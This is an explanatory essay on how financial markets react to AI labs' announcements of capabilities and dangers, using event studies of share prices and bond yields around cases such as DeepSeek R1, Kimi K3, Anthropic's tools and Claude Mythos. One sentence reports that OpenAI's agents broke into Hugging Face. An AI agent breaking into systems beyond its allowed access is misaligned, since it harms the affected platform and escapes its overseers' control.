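# How Markets Price Disclosures of Dangerous AI Capabilities, and What That Does to the Incentive to Disclose

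## What a price reaction can show, and whose shares can be watched

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, sometimes announce that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning that it can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Sometimes they announce that a model has already done damage. In 2026, share prices moved after several of these announcements. The affected shares were more often those of the lab's suppliers, owners, customers and rivals than those of the lab itself.

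The price moves matter because a lab largely chooses what to reveal and when. If candour regularly cost the company money, its managers would have a reason to say less or to say it later, whereas they would have a reason to dramatise if it regularly raised the company's value. It is an empirical question whether the market makes it costly or profitable for a lab to say that its model is dangerous.

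Economists measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected without it. Few formal event studies of danger disclosures exist. For most of the 2026 cases, the only figure is a raw price move, the percentage rise or fall reported in the press. It reflects both the news and everything else that happened in the market that day.

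### Four kinds of news

A capability disclosure is a statement that a model can do something dangerous, such as Anthropic's statements in the first half of 2026 about the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos. It gives investors both good and bad news, so the lab's value could rise or fall. A model that can break into well-defended software is probably also good at ordinary programming, which could bring in revenue, but the same ability makes restrictions, lawsuits and a delayed release more likely.

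An incident disclosure is a statement that a model has done something harmful or escaped its developer's control. OpenAI made one in July 2026, when it reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investors learn something about the developer's safeguards from such a disclosure, and an injured party may sue.

Public warnings by executives often contain no new facts about any model. When the heads of AI companies called for slower development in the autumn of 2026, if the calls changed anything, it was investors' expectations about regulation and about spending on chips and data centres. Such changes can move share prices, though mostly those of companies other than the speaker's.

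Risk factors, which are statements in a securities filing of what could harm the company or its investors, are the hardest disclosures to date and to interpret. They reach the market inside a long document full of other news, and companies write many of them. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) cites an increase of roughly 700% in AI-related disclosures in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies between fiscal years 2019 and 2024. By the end of that period, most of the AI discussion appeared under "Risk Factors", so another AI risk factor may tell investors very little.

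### How an event study works

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) is still a standard reference for the procedure. The researcher first chooses the event window, the days over which to measure the reaction. A window written [-1,+1] runs from the day before the announcement to the day after. The day after is included to capture reactions to announcements that companies make after the exchange closes.

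Next comes the estimation window, often the 120 trading days before the event window, which supplies a record of how the share normally behaves. The two windows should not overlap, since otherwise the reaction would enter the definition of normal. On the data from the estimation window the researcher fits the market model by ordinary least squares:

R = a + bRm + e

R is the share's return on a given day and Rm the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant a (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the index does not move, b (beta) measures how strongly the share follows the index, and e is the residual, the part of the day's return that the index does not explain. For each day of the event window, the abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that the fitted model predicts:

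AR = R − (a + bRm)

The sum of the abnormal returns over the event window is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. To judge whether it is large, researchers compare it with its standard error. For one share on one day, the standard error is close to the standard deviation of the residuals in the estimation window, which is the typical size of the share's unexplained daily moves. Uncertainty about a and b adds a little to it, but less when the estimation window is longer. The abnormal return divided by its standard error is the t-value. By convention, a t-value above about 2 or below about -2 counts as evidence that the return was not due to chance alone.

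In an invented example, a lab announces that its AI model can find and exploit software flaws, and a cybersecurity company's share falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1.5%. If the share has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of 0, the market model predicts a fall of 1.2 × 1.5% = 1.8%, so the abnormal return is −4.2%. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 2.5%, the t-value is −1.7. A newspaper would report a 6% plunge, but there is a fair chance that the share would have had a bad day anyway.

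Averaging across more shares should help, but less so if the shares tend to move together. For N shares whose residuals have standard deviation s and a common correlation r, the variance of the average abnormal return is (s²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r]. The table applies this formula to ten cybersecurity companies, each with an abnormal return of −4.2%. It also includes a single share measured over three days, with the whole effect falling on one day.

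| Case | Abnormal return | Standard error | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one day | −4.2% | 2.5% | −1.7 |
| One share, three-day window | −4.2% | 4.3% | −1.0 |
| Ten shares, residuals independent | −4.2% | 0.8% | −5.3 |
| Ten shares, residuals correlated at 0.5 | −4.2% | 1.9% | −2.3 |

With a correlation of 0.5, no number of additional shares would take the t-value past −2.4. This problem is usual with danger disclosures, because one announcement affects a whole industry on a single date, and ten falling shares are then nearer to one observation than to ten. MacKinlay calls the problem clustering and describes two ways to handle it. A researcher can combine the shares into a portfolio and study its return, whose day-to-day variation already reflects the correlation. Or the researcher can test the shares jointly without averaging them, which allows some to rise while others fall,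 but this test often misses real effects. With the portfolio method, if the same news hurts some security companies and helps others, the average return may be near zero even though the news mattered to all of them.

MacKinlay illustrates the method with a study of 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies of the Dow Jones Industrial index from 1989 to 1993, which gives an idea of how much data a firm conclusion needs. On the day of the announcement, companies whose earnings beat forecasts by more than 2.5% had an average abnormal return of 0.965%, with a t-value of 9.28. Those that fell short by more than 2.5% had an average of −0.679% and a t-value of −6.93. Both estimates are very secure, but the bad-news average rests on 238 announcements, and its standard error implies that a single company's unexplained daily move was about 1.5%. A researcher with just one of those announcements,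 and the same −0.679%, would have had a t-value of about −0.4. MacKinlay concludes that "tests with one event observation are not likely to be useful", and each of the major danger disclosures of 2026 is one such observation.

The companies whose earnings came in close to forecasts had an average abnormal return of −0.091%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Prices move when news surprises investors. If investors already assume that the next model will be better at hacking than the last, a lab's value will not change when it publishes an alarming but accurate statement saying so. A flat price on the day therefore does not show that investors are indifferent to the danger.

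### Threats to the inference

An abnormal return describes how a price moved relative to a statistical benchmark. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* stresses that attributing this movement to the announcement requires further assumptions. The circumstances of AI disclosures make most of these assumptions harder to justify.

According to Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, the event date should be the day the market first learns the news, which may be well before the official announcement. In the earnings study, the bad-news companies had already accumulated an abnormal return of −0.86% over the twenty trading days before they reported, more than they lost on the day itself. The same problem arises when a lab briefs governments, customers or journalists before it publishes, or when the news leaks. A longer window would catch the early movement, but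 every added day brings in noise, and the table above shows that three days are enough to cut a t-value of −1.7 to −1.0. Ekkayokkaya advises keeping the window as short as possible, which makes sense if the researcher is sure of the date.

Other news may arrive on the same day. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame give the example of a company whose admission to the S&P index falls on 11 September 2001. In a less extreme case, shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owns part of OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% on Monday 14 September 2026, as AI stocks dropped on calls for a slowdown. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the fall together with a Bloomberg story that SoftBank had secured a loan of $11.87 billion for its OpenAI investment, above its target of $10 billion. The 13% is the unadjusted fall at the day's low point.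 An event study could remove the part due to the general market, but with daily prices it could not separate the effect of the calls for a slowdown from that of the loan.

Selection bias is harder to notice because it enters before anyone calculates anything. Journalists write about a disclosure and the market when the market has moved, so a list of cases drawn from their articles will leave out the disclosures that nobody traded on. It can also include price moves that the disclosures didn't cause. If the invented security share's residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5%, it will have an abnormal return of −4.2% or worse on about one trading day in 21, or roughly a dozen times a year, with no special news. In a year with as many AI announcements as 2026, a reporter could nearly always find one to explain such a return. The remedy is to list the disclosures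 first, using a rule that ignores prices, and then look up the returns.

The choice of benchmark can also distort the result. Event studies in securities litigation commonly add an industry index to the market index to remove the effect of anything that moved the whole sector. Johannesson and colleagues, who work at the consultancy The Brattle Group, explain why this fails when news about one company changes the value of its peers, which economists call a spillover. Their first example is Intel, which disclosed in July 2020 that its next generation of chips would be late. Intel's share price fell and that of its competitor AMD rose. AMD's rise would have lifted any index that included it, so the model would have predicted too high a return for Intel, and Intel's abnormal return would have overstated the damage.

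Peers' shares can also move in the same direction. In June 2021 the US drug regulator approved Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and shares rose in both Biogen and Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar treatment. Subtracting the return on an industry index then removes part of the effect, so the estimate for Biogen is too small. Danger disclosures that affect a whole sector produce the same bias. Suppose that in the invented case the researcher replaces the broad market with an index of cybersecurity companies, that the index fell 5% on the same announcement, and that the share has a beta of 1 and an alpha of 0 against it. The abnormal return shrinks from −4.2% to −1%, even though the share fell by the same amount.

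Johannesson and colleagues think AI makes the problem more acute, because the peers need not be obvious competitors. They cite the fall in the shares of the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer in early February 2026, when Anthropic introduced a plug-in that reviews documents and sorts confidentiality agreements. They report the direction of those moves but do not estimate abnormal returns. As remedies, they suggest that a researcher can drop the affected peers from the index, build a different index, use the broad market alone, or look at prices minute by minute around the announcement. A researcher can also predict what the industry index would have done given the market, and use that prediction in place of the index's actual return. The market-only model is contaminated in the same way if the news also moves the broad market, as a credible threat to AI spending might.

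Even a flawless estimate of a price reaction would measure only how much the company's owners gained or lost, which is what bears on the incentive to disclose. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect those owners to receive. It reflects harm to anyone else only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it, through damages, fines, lost customers or new rules. A lab could disclose a capability that puts hospitals at risk and see its value rise because the same capability sells, and a company that sells protection could gain because the threat is real. A rise in price is therefore no evidence that a disclosure was harmless, and a fall does not measure how many people the capability puts at risk.

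### Whose shares can be watched

Researchers can measure that gain or loss directly only if the lab's shares are traded. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft develop AI models and have price histories long enough for an estimation window. But they are large companies that earn most of their money from established businesses, so a statement about one model's dangers would have to be very grave to stand out from the ordinary movement of their shares.

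The developer xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has traded only since 12 June 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares at $135 (Tech Times, *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq*, 2026), and the first trade was at $150 (Associated Press, *SpaceX opens 11% higher at $150 a share*, 2026). A new listing makes a poor subject for an event study. SpaceX had fewer than 120 trading days of price history until the start of December 2026, and some of the early demand for its shares had nothing to do with news. Tech Times noted that index funds had to buy them within ten trading days. The share price also reflects SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses, not just xAI.

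Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, after most of the year's disclosures, and had traded on eleven days by 4 December. With so little data, a researcher can fall back on what MacKinlay calls the market-adjusted return model, which sets alpha to 0 and beta to 1. In the invented example, this would change the abnormal return only from −4.2% to −4.5%, but the difference would be large for a share that swings much more widely than the market. MacKinlay recommends such restricted models only where nothing better is available. The short record also leaves little data for estimating the share's normal variation, which a reliable t-value requires.

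OpenAI has no listed shares, and its valuation comes from occasional financing rounds, which put it at $300 billion in March 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) gives several reasons not to treat such a figure as the value of the business. Investors in these rounds may hold preferred shares, with protections that other shareholders lack, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares can overstate what the company is worth. Some investors also sell computing services to the lab and can profit from those sales as well as from their stake. The greater problem for measuring reactions to disclosures is that rounds are months apart, and the business can change a great deal between them. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, while its annualised revenue rose from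 $14 billion to more than $47 billion. The effect of anything Anthropic disclosed about dangerous capabilities in those months cannot be separated from the effect of that revenue growth.

That leaves proxy shares, the shares of the many listed companies that investors watch because they own part of an unlisted lab, supply it or depend on it. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, March 2026) described how large technology companies had built growing, non-controlling stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, partly as a hedge on their own AI work. The two proxies that matter most for OpenAI are SoftBank and Microsoft.

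SoftBank Group (2026) announced in February that a further $30 billion would bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. It paid the last $10 billion on 1 October with money from a bond issue, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its November results. At the March valuation the stake was worth about $111 billion. SoftBank's share price is the closest thing to a traded price for OpenAI, but it is noisy. The shares fell 13% in June 2026 on reports that OpenAI might postpone its stock market listing, as IANS reported in *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026). On 20 November they fell by as much as 16.58% during a broad decline in Asian technology shares. EconoTimes covered that day's fall in *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).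 Both are raw price moves, and neither followed a danger disclosure by OpenAI, yet both were at least as large as the September fall that coincided with the calls for a slowdown. A single 13% drop in SoftBank's shares is therefore weak evidence of how investors judge AI risk.

Microsoft owns more of OpenAI, about 27% if all convertible holdings become shares, according to its filing for the quarter to March (om.co, *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI*, 2026). The figure was unchanged in July, and Microsoft had booked a $3.2 billion gain in one quarter on the $5 billion it put into Anthropic in November 2025 (IT之家, *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元*, 2026). Microsoft also supplies OpenAI, which accounted for $10 billion of its revenue, about 11% of the total, in the quarter to 30 September (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). So bad news for OpenAI could, on the same day, reduce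 the value of Microsoft's stake, threaten a large customer's orders and benefit Microsoft's investment in a rival lab.

Microsoft's size makes the effect even harder to detect. At the March valuation, its share of OpenAI was worth about $230 billion. Assume that Microsoft's own market value is roughly $3 trillion and that its residuals have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the figure implied by MacKinlay's Dow companies. A disclosure that destroyed a tenth of OpenAI's value in a day would then lower Microsoft's price by about 0.8% through the stake, half of an ordinary day's unexplained movement. OpenAI would have to lose nearly 40% of its value between one close and the next for the loss on the stake alone to reach a t-value of −2.

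## Announcements of capability without a warning: model releases and workplace tools

Most announcements of new AI capabilities include no warning. A lab releases a model, or a tool that takes over some office task, and tells customers what they can do with it. Share prices respond to these announcements too, and that response is the baseline for judging reactions to warnings. Since a dangerous model is also a capable one, part of any fall in share prices after a warning may be a response to the model's capability rather than its danger.

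The baseline is imperfect because labs usually publish safety test results when they release a major model. In the cases below, though, the headlines were not about danger.

### Share prices around model releases

Most frontier labs had no listed shares when they released the models that researchers have studied so far, so researchers have to decide which other companies' shares should react to a release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses past prices to identify those companies. Its usage data come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide use. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

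For every week, they calculate the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in active users. They combine the three growth rates into a single number, the AI factor, using the weights that capture as much of their common movement as possible. Then they regress each US company's weekly return on the AI factor and the market over the previous 13 weeks:

R = a + bRm + cF + e

This adds an AI factor, F, to the market model. R and Rm here exclude the interest an investor could have earned on safe short-term debt. The coefficient c is the company's AI beta. In weeks when AI use grew unusually fast, a share with a high AI beta has tended to do better than the market's return alone would predict.

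Companies outside technology can have high AI betas. Retailers have the highest average, health companies have the lowest, and the high-technology industry's average is close to zero. In the S&P 500, the advertising-software company AppLovin ranks highest and the vaccine maker Moderna lowest, and the chip designer AMD is among the bottom fifteen. Estimating three coefficients from only thirteen weeks of data makes any one company's AI beta imprecise. Borri and colleagues reduce the noise by sorting about 3,400 shares into five groups by AI beta each week and measuring how far the top fifth outperforms the bottom fifth.

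Their event study applies this measure to 29 releases by five frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by others, including xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. They take the release dates from model documentation and company announcements, which largely avoids the selection bias of starting from press reports about market moves. For each release, they estimate normal returns from the trading days between 250 and 30 days before it.

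The table shows the average abnormal return of the high-beta group minus that of the low-beta group, with t-values in brackets. The "more factors" column also adjusts for company size, valuation, profitability, investment and recent price momentum.

| Event window | Frontier releases, market model | Frontier releases, more factors | Other releases, market model |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-1,+1] | 1.1% (2.2) | 0.6% (1.6) | 0.3% (0.9) |
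| [0,+1] | 0.7% (1.8) | 0.5% (1.5) | 0.2% (0.8) |
| [0,+5] | 1.2% (2.1) | 0.9% (1.8) | 0.7% (1.8) |

Two of the three frontier estimates have t-values above 2 under the market model, but none does when the extra factors are added. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size depends on what counts as a normal return. The main text of the paper gives a higher figure of 1.7% for the window [0,+5], which is a raw return. High-beta shares beat low-beta shares by 0.6% in an average week of the sample, so they would have beaten them by about 0.7% over six trading days without any release.

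The result for other providers is weaker, with no t-value above 2, but this does not show that investors respond only to frontier providers. In the window [-1,+1], the frontier effect is larger by 0.8 percentage points, but if the two estimates are independent, the t-value of that difference is only about 1.4. In the window [0,+5], the t-value of the difference is about 0.7.

The standard errors also show that a single announcement can reveal little. For the window [-1,+1], the standard error over 29 frontier releases is 0.49%, so the gap between high-beta and low-beta shares typically varies by about 2.7% from one release to another. A single release with the average effect of 1.1% would therefore have a t-value of only 0.4.

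### Bond yields around model releases

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect and how much they value future money. A government bond makes fixed payments, so its price depends mainly on how much investors value future money. Economists usually discuss bonds in terms of the yield, the annual return from buying a bond at today's price and holding it to maturity. The yield falls when the price rises.

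Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use US government bonds to study whether investors expect AI to change living standards drastically. Their reasoning follows from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + γg + p − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is impatience, g is expected consumption growth, σ² is uncertainty about that growth, γ is risk aversion, and p is the annual probability of an outcome that makes savings worthless, which could be either human extinction or unlimited abundance. People save less when they expect to be much richer or doubt that they will live to spend their savings, and this pushes interest rates up. Uncertainty about growth makes them save more, which pushes rates down. According to the formula, the greatest hopes and the greatest fears about AI should therefore both raise long-term yields.

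The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, Treasury yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points). They began to fall before the release and were still lower about six weeks after it. In its summary of an earlier version, MIT Sloan wrongly reported that bond prices fell, when they rose as yields fell.

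Many other things move bond yields over several weeks, so Andrews and Farboodi compare their result with results from dates drawn at random within the same calendar years. The falls remain statistically significant at many maturities. Andrews and Farboodi also divide the releases by how the median forecast moved afterward on Metaculus, a forecasting site where users predict when general AI will arrive. Yields fell significantly only around releases after which the forecast moved earlier, which they count as good news about the pace of progress.

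*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found that the results depend heavily on which models are studied. Andrews and Farboodi studied mostly closed models, which only their developers can run or modify. Björkegren added open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. The sample ends in August 2025 and has 24 closed and 23 open releases. For each release, Björkegren measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before to 15 after, relative to trend.

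30-year yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The evidence for the fall and for the difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for the rise, which is statistically significant in only some versions of the calculation. However, the difference loses significance in some tests that leave out a few releases. When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the average change is close to zero. Neither model quality nor the developer's country explains the split. Movement in the Metaculus forecast does not explain it either, which fits poorly with the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found in a different sample.

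Björkegren also gives a reason to doubt the size of the original estimates. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper used releases from 2023 and 2024. Added together, its estimates imply that those releases left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, which is a very large effect for a few product launches when the average yield was about 4.25%.

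Even if the fall around closed releases is real, its meaning is disputed. On the simplest reading of the formula, investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to think an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would correspond to a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth, if γ is 2, or of 0.098 points in p. They find that uncertainty explains little of the fall. But it would be strange for investors to expect less growth after learning that AI is progressing faster.

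Other explanations do not require this conclusion. The gains from AI may go largely to wealthy households, which save much of what they receive and so increase demand for safe bonds. Or shareholders may gain while the households whose saving determines bond prices expect to lose, so yields fall even though the economy as a whole is expected to grow.

thetwocents, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a reading based on public finances. When the economy grows faster, US tax revenue rises much more than public spending does, so the government is better able to pay its debts and its bonds become more valuable. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, if markets priced it in fully. They cite a fall of 6.6 basis points in the ten-year yield over three days around 17 releases.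 By their estimate, that would correspond to an upgrade in expected growth of about 0.01 percentage points.

The same kind of evidence can indicate a downgrade or an upgrade, depending on the model. The fiscal reading requires that Congress not use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as the post acknowledges. It is also hard to reconcile with Björkegren's result, because yields rose around the release of open models, which should raise productivity and tax revenue too.

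The term p is the part of this work most relevant to warnings. If investors took a warning of catastrophe literally, long-term yields should rise. But even an alarming increase in p, of 0.1 percentage points a year, would add only ten basis points. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases to detect a movement of about that size, so one warning could shift investors' beliefs considerably without causing a clearly detectable change in yields.

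### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two releases by Chinese labs coincided with market falls large enough for economists to study individually. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones, and neither developer had listed shares. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how other companies' shares moved. The table shows raw changes between the closing prices on the first and last days shown.

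| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount in both cases. Suppliers of computing power, above all the chip designer NVIDIA, lost the most in January 2025, while Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that compete with Moonshot, lost the most in July 2026.

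Taboga attributes the difference to what each release implied about costs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, a comparable reasoning model. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. If good models were that cheap to build and run, the world might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above several slightly weaker models, so investors had little reason to revise their estimates of chip demand. Its release did show that one more company could sell a model near the frontier, which was worst for labs that had little else to sell. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but it has a large cloud and retail business, and its shares barely moved.

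Taboga warns that these are unadjusted returns and does not try to isolate the effect of either release. Both periods were during an earnings season. In the July 2026 period, semiconductor shares also fell more widely and the war between the United States and Iran re-escalated. Other news could have offset the effect of a release or added to it, so the effect could have been larger or smaller than the fall in share prices.

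As a rough adjustment, subtracting the fall in the S&P 500 from NVIDIA's fall leaves −15.5% for the one trading day between the close on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January. Even if NVIDIA's unexplained daily moves were typically as large as 3%, the t-value would be about −5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The link to DeepSeek is still an inference from what market participants said at the time and from the pattern of losses across companies. A similar inference is much weaker for the July 2026 falls, which happened during a war and a semiconductor sell-off.

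The dates also show that a short event window can miss a delayed reaction. R1 came out a week before the large fall, on a day when US exchanges were closed, so a window of [-1,+1] around the release would have ended on 22 January, too early to include it. Taboga avoids this by choosing the period in which commentators saw a reaction, but a researcher who picks dates by looking at prices can always find a large move. Borri and colleagues list 27 January in their calendar as the day the market recognised R1's importance, but their event study uses the release date, so the fall is inside its [0,+5] window but outside the shorter ones.

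Later events did not bear out the fear about chips. NVIDIA's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. The fall in its share price reflected investors' fears on one day, and shareholders took the loss that day whether or not those fears were justified. A lab that worries about its own share price would also have to consider such immediate reactions.

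### The Cowork plug-ins

In February 2026, the news that moved markets was more about workplace tools than models. Anthropic had added plug-ins that adapted Cowork, its AI agent for office work, to particular jobs such as reviewing legal documents. Johannesson and colleagues cite the falls in publishers' shares as an example of spillover. Those falls were part of a broader sell-off that erased about $285 billion in market value, according to press reports.

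That total is a raw price move in dollars, and it depends on which companies the reporter counts. A loss of $285 billion is 10% of the value of a group of companies worth $2.85 trillion, but less than 3% for a group worth $10 trillion. Calculating an abnormal return from the total requires a list of the companies and a benchmark.

Software shares were already sliding before the plug-ins appeared, and investors had worried for months that AI would take business from software companies. The shares might have kept falling without Anthropic, but that trend is a weak explanation for the size of a one-day fall. A share that loses 30% over four months falls by only about 0.4% on an average trading day, so a sudden drop of several percent needs some other cause. An event study would include the earlier trend in alpha.

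The objection is more serious when it concerns the cause of the fall. Nervous shareholders may sell on slight news, and the plug-ins may have prompted them to act on an existing fear. The fall would then be weak evidence of how much the tools were worth. Share prices are also usually more volatile when a sector is falling. If a researcher estimates a share's normal variation from a calmer period, an ordinary bad day during the decline will look statistically significant.

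### Code modernisation and the 31-company study

Later that month, Anthropic published material on using its AI agents to modernise code written in COBOL, a programming language dating from 1959. Many banks and insurers still run core systems written in COBOL and pay outside firms to maintain or replace them. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, estimated abnormal returns for 31 companies around this and two related announcements.

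Eight of the companies were legacy-service vendors such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, which earn money from maintaining or modernising old systems. Sixteen were financial companies likely to use such systems, including JPMorgan, American Express and MetLife. The other seven were Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake. Gong expected the vendors to lose revenue if AI made modernisation cheaper, while the financial companies might benefit from lower costs.

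| Event date and window | Legacy-service vendors | Financial users |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January, [-1,+1] | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February, [-1,+1] | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 24 February, [0,+1] | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| 24 February, [-3,+3] | −7.6% | −4.8% |
| 5 March, [-1,+1] | 0.0% | −3.1% |

Gong measured these average CARs against an equally weighted benchmark of the seven software and infrastructure companies, not against the whole market.

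Measuring the vendors against other software companies addresses the objection that their shares fell only because software shares were falling. A general fall does not by itself produce a negative abnormal return for the vendors, whose shares have to fall by more than they normally would when software falls. The drawback is the spillover problem that Johannesson and colleagues describe. If investors concluded that AI agents threatened benchmark companies such as ServiceNow and Salesforce as well as IBM, the vendors' abnormal returns understate the damage. Trading in the seven benchmark companies rose almost as far above normal as trading in the vendors' shares, which suggests that the news mattered to them too. The study cannot show whether they lost value, because their average abnormal return is zero by construction.

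The benchmark suits the financial companies less well. It removes the effect of news about software but not of news about banks and insurers, so a general fall in financial shares would look like a reaction to AI. The figure could also be negative if software shares rose and bank shares did not. The −2.6% for financial users is therefore hard to interpret, especially as Gong had reasons to expect a gain.

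The vendors lost only 0.9% in the window [0,+1], which starts on the event date of 24 February. Nearly all of the 6.4% loss therefore came on 23 February, when the television channel CNBC covered the story. Gong reasonably treats the two dates as one event, but a reader could mistake 24 February for the day of the reaction. The longest window also includes the launch of Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool that searches software for flaws, so its larger figures may combine responses to two products.

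The vendors' average has a standard error of 1.4%, which gives a t-value of about −4.6, but the true uncertainty is probably larger. The benchmark group also has a standard error, even though its average is fixed at zero, so these standard errors must measure how much the companies in a group differ from one another. They leave out any shock that hit all eight vendors on the same day, which is the clustering problem again.

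Gong also ran a regression across the 31 companies that controls for how often their filings mention old software. Vendors' returns were 2.6 percentage points lower in this regression (t = −1.95), and the mentions had no clear effect. The regression explains only 17% of the variation in returns, but the reported averages and standard errors suggest that the vendor label alone should explain about a third, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory. The results support the view that investors singled out companies whose revenue depended on work that AI might take over, but the evidence is too weak to justify a figure as precise as −6.4%.

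### Who bears the losses

In all of these episodes, the largest measured effects were on companies that had announced nothing. NVIDIA's shares fell after DeepSeek released its model, Zhipu AI's fell after Moonshot released its own, and those of publishers and consultancies fell after Anthropic released its tools. Investors seem to have sold shares in companies whose future revenue the new capability threatened, whether they were suppliers, rivals or sellers of competing services.

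This pattern is partly a result of what researchers can observe. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so researchers could not measure how the announcements affected their share prices. Taboga reports that futures contracts tied to Anthropic and OpenAI, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell by 1.8% and 5.0% around the release of Kimi K3, but the contracts may trade too thinly to be reliable, and neither lab released that model. The sample of Borri and colleagues includes releases by Google and Meta, whose parent companies are listed, but their measure compares broad groups of shares and does not isolate the company making the announcement. The evidence therefore establishes that spillovers can be large, but not that the announcer's own value changes little.

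A fall in IBM's shares doesn't directly cost an unlisted lab money, and it may even be a good sign if investors expect some of the vendors' lost revenue to go to the lab. The lab's large shareholders are more exposed. Microsoft, for instance, owns part of OpenAI and Anthropic but also sells the kind of software that their products might displace, so lost software sales can offset the gains on its stakes.

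These cases make the market's response to later disclosures of danger harder to interpret, because ordinary good news about AI can lower the share prices of exposed companies by several percent. If a lab warns that its model can find flaws in software and the shares of security companies fall, the reason may be that investors expect the model to compete with those companies. It would be clearer that investors were pricing the danger if the lab's own value fell, or if shares fell at companies that the model could harm but would never compete with, such as hospital operators.

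## Claude Mythos and the cybersecurity companies, February to June 2026

In the first half of 2026, cybersecurity companies' shares fell after three pieces of news from Anthropic: first the launch of a tool that repairs software, then a leaked warning about a model that could break into software, and finally the official announcement of that model, Claude Mythos Preview. In June, one of these companies, CrowdStrike, reported that Mythos had brought it a rush of customers.

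Investors may have sold because they feared competition from AI that does the work security companies charge for, or because they feared attacks that existing security products cannot stop. Only the second fear is a response to danger. All the figures for these days are raw price moves reported in the press, and the only possible adjustment is to subtract the S&P 500's return.

### A defensive tool in February

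At 1:00 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 20 February, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, which searches a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to approve. Shares in cybersecurity companies began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). CTech's *Cyber stocks plunge, but Anthropic’s security tool isn’t a killer app* reports that CrowdStrike fell 8% that day, Okta 9.2%, and JFrog, whose products manage and scan code before its release, nearly 25%. The Global X Cybersecurity fund fell 4.9%. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the S&P 500 rose 0.7% that day, so a falling market does not explain the losses.

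This fall is easier to attribute than the later ones because its exact hour is known. Any other cause would have had to appear within the same few minutes.

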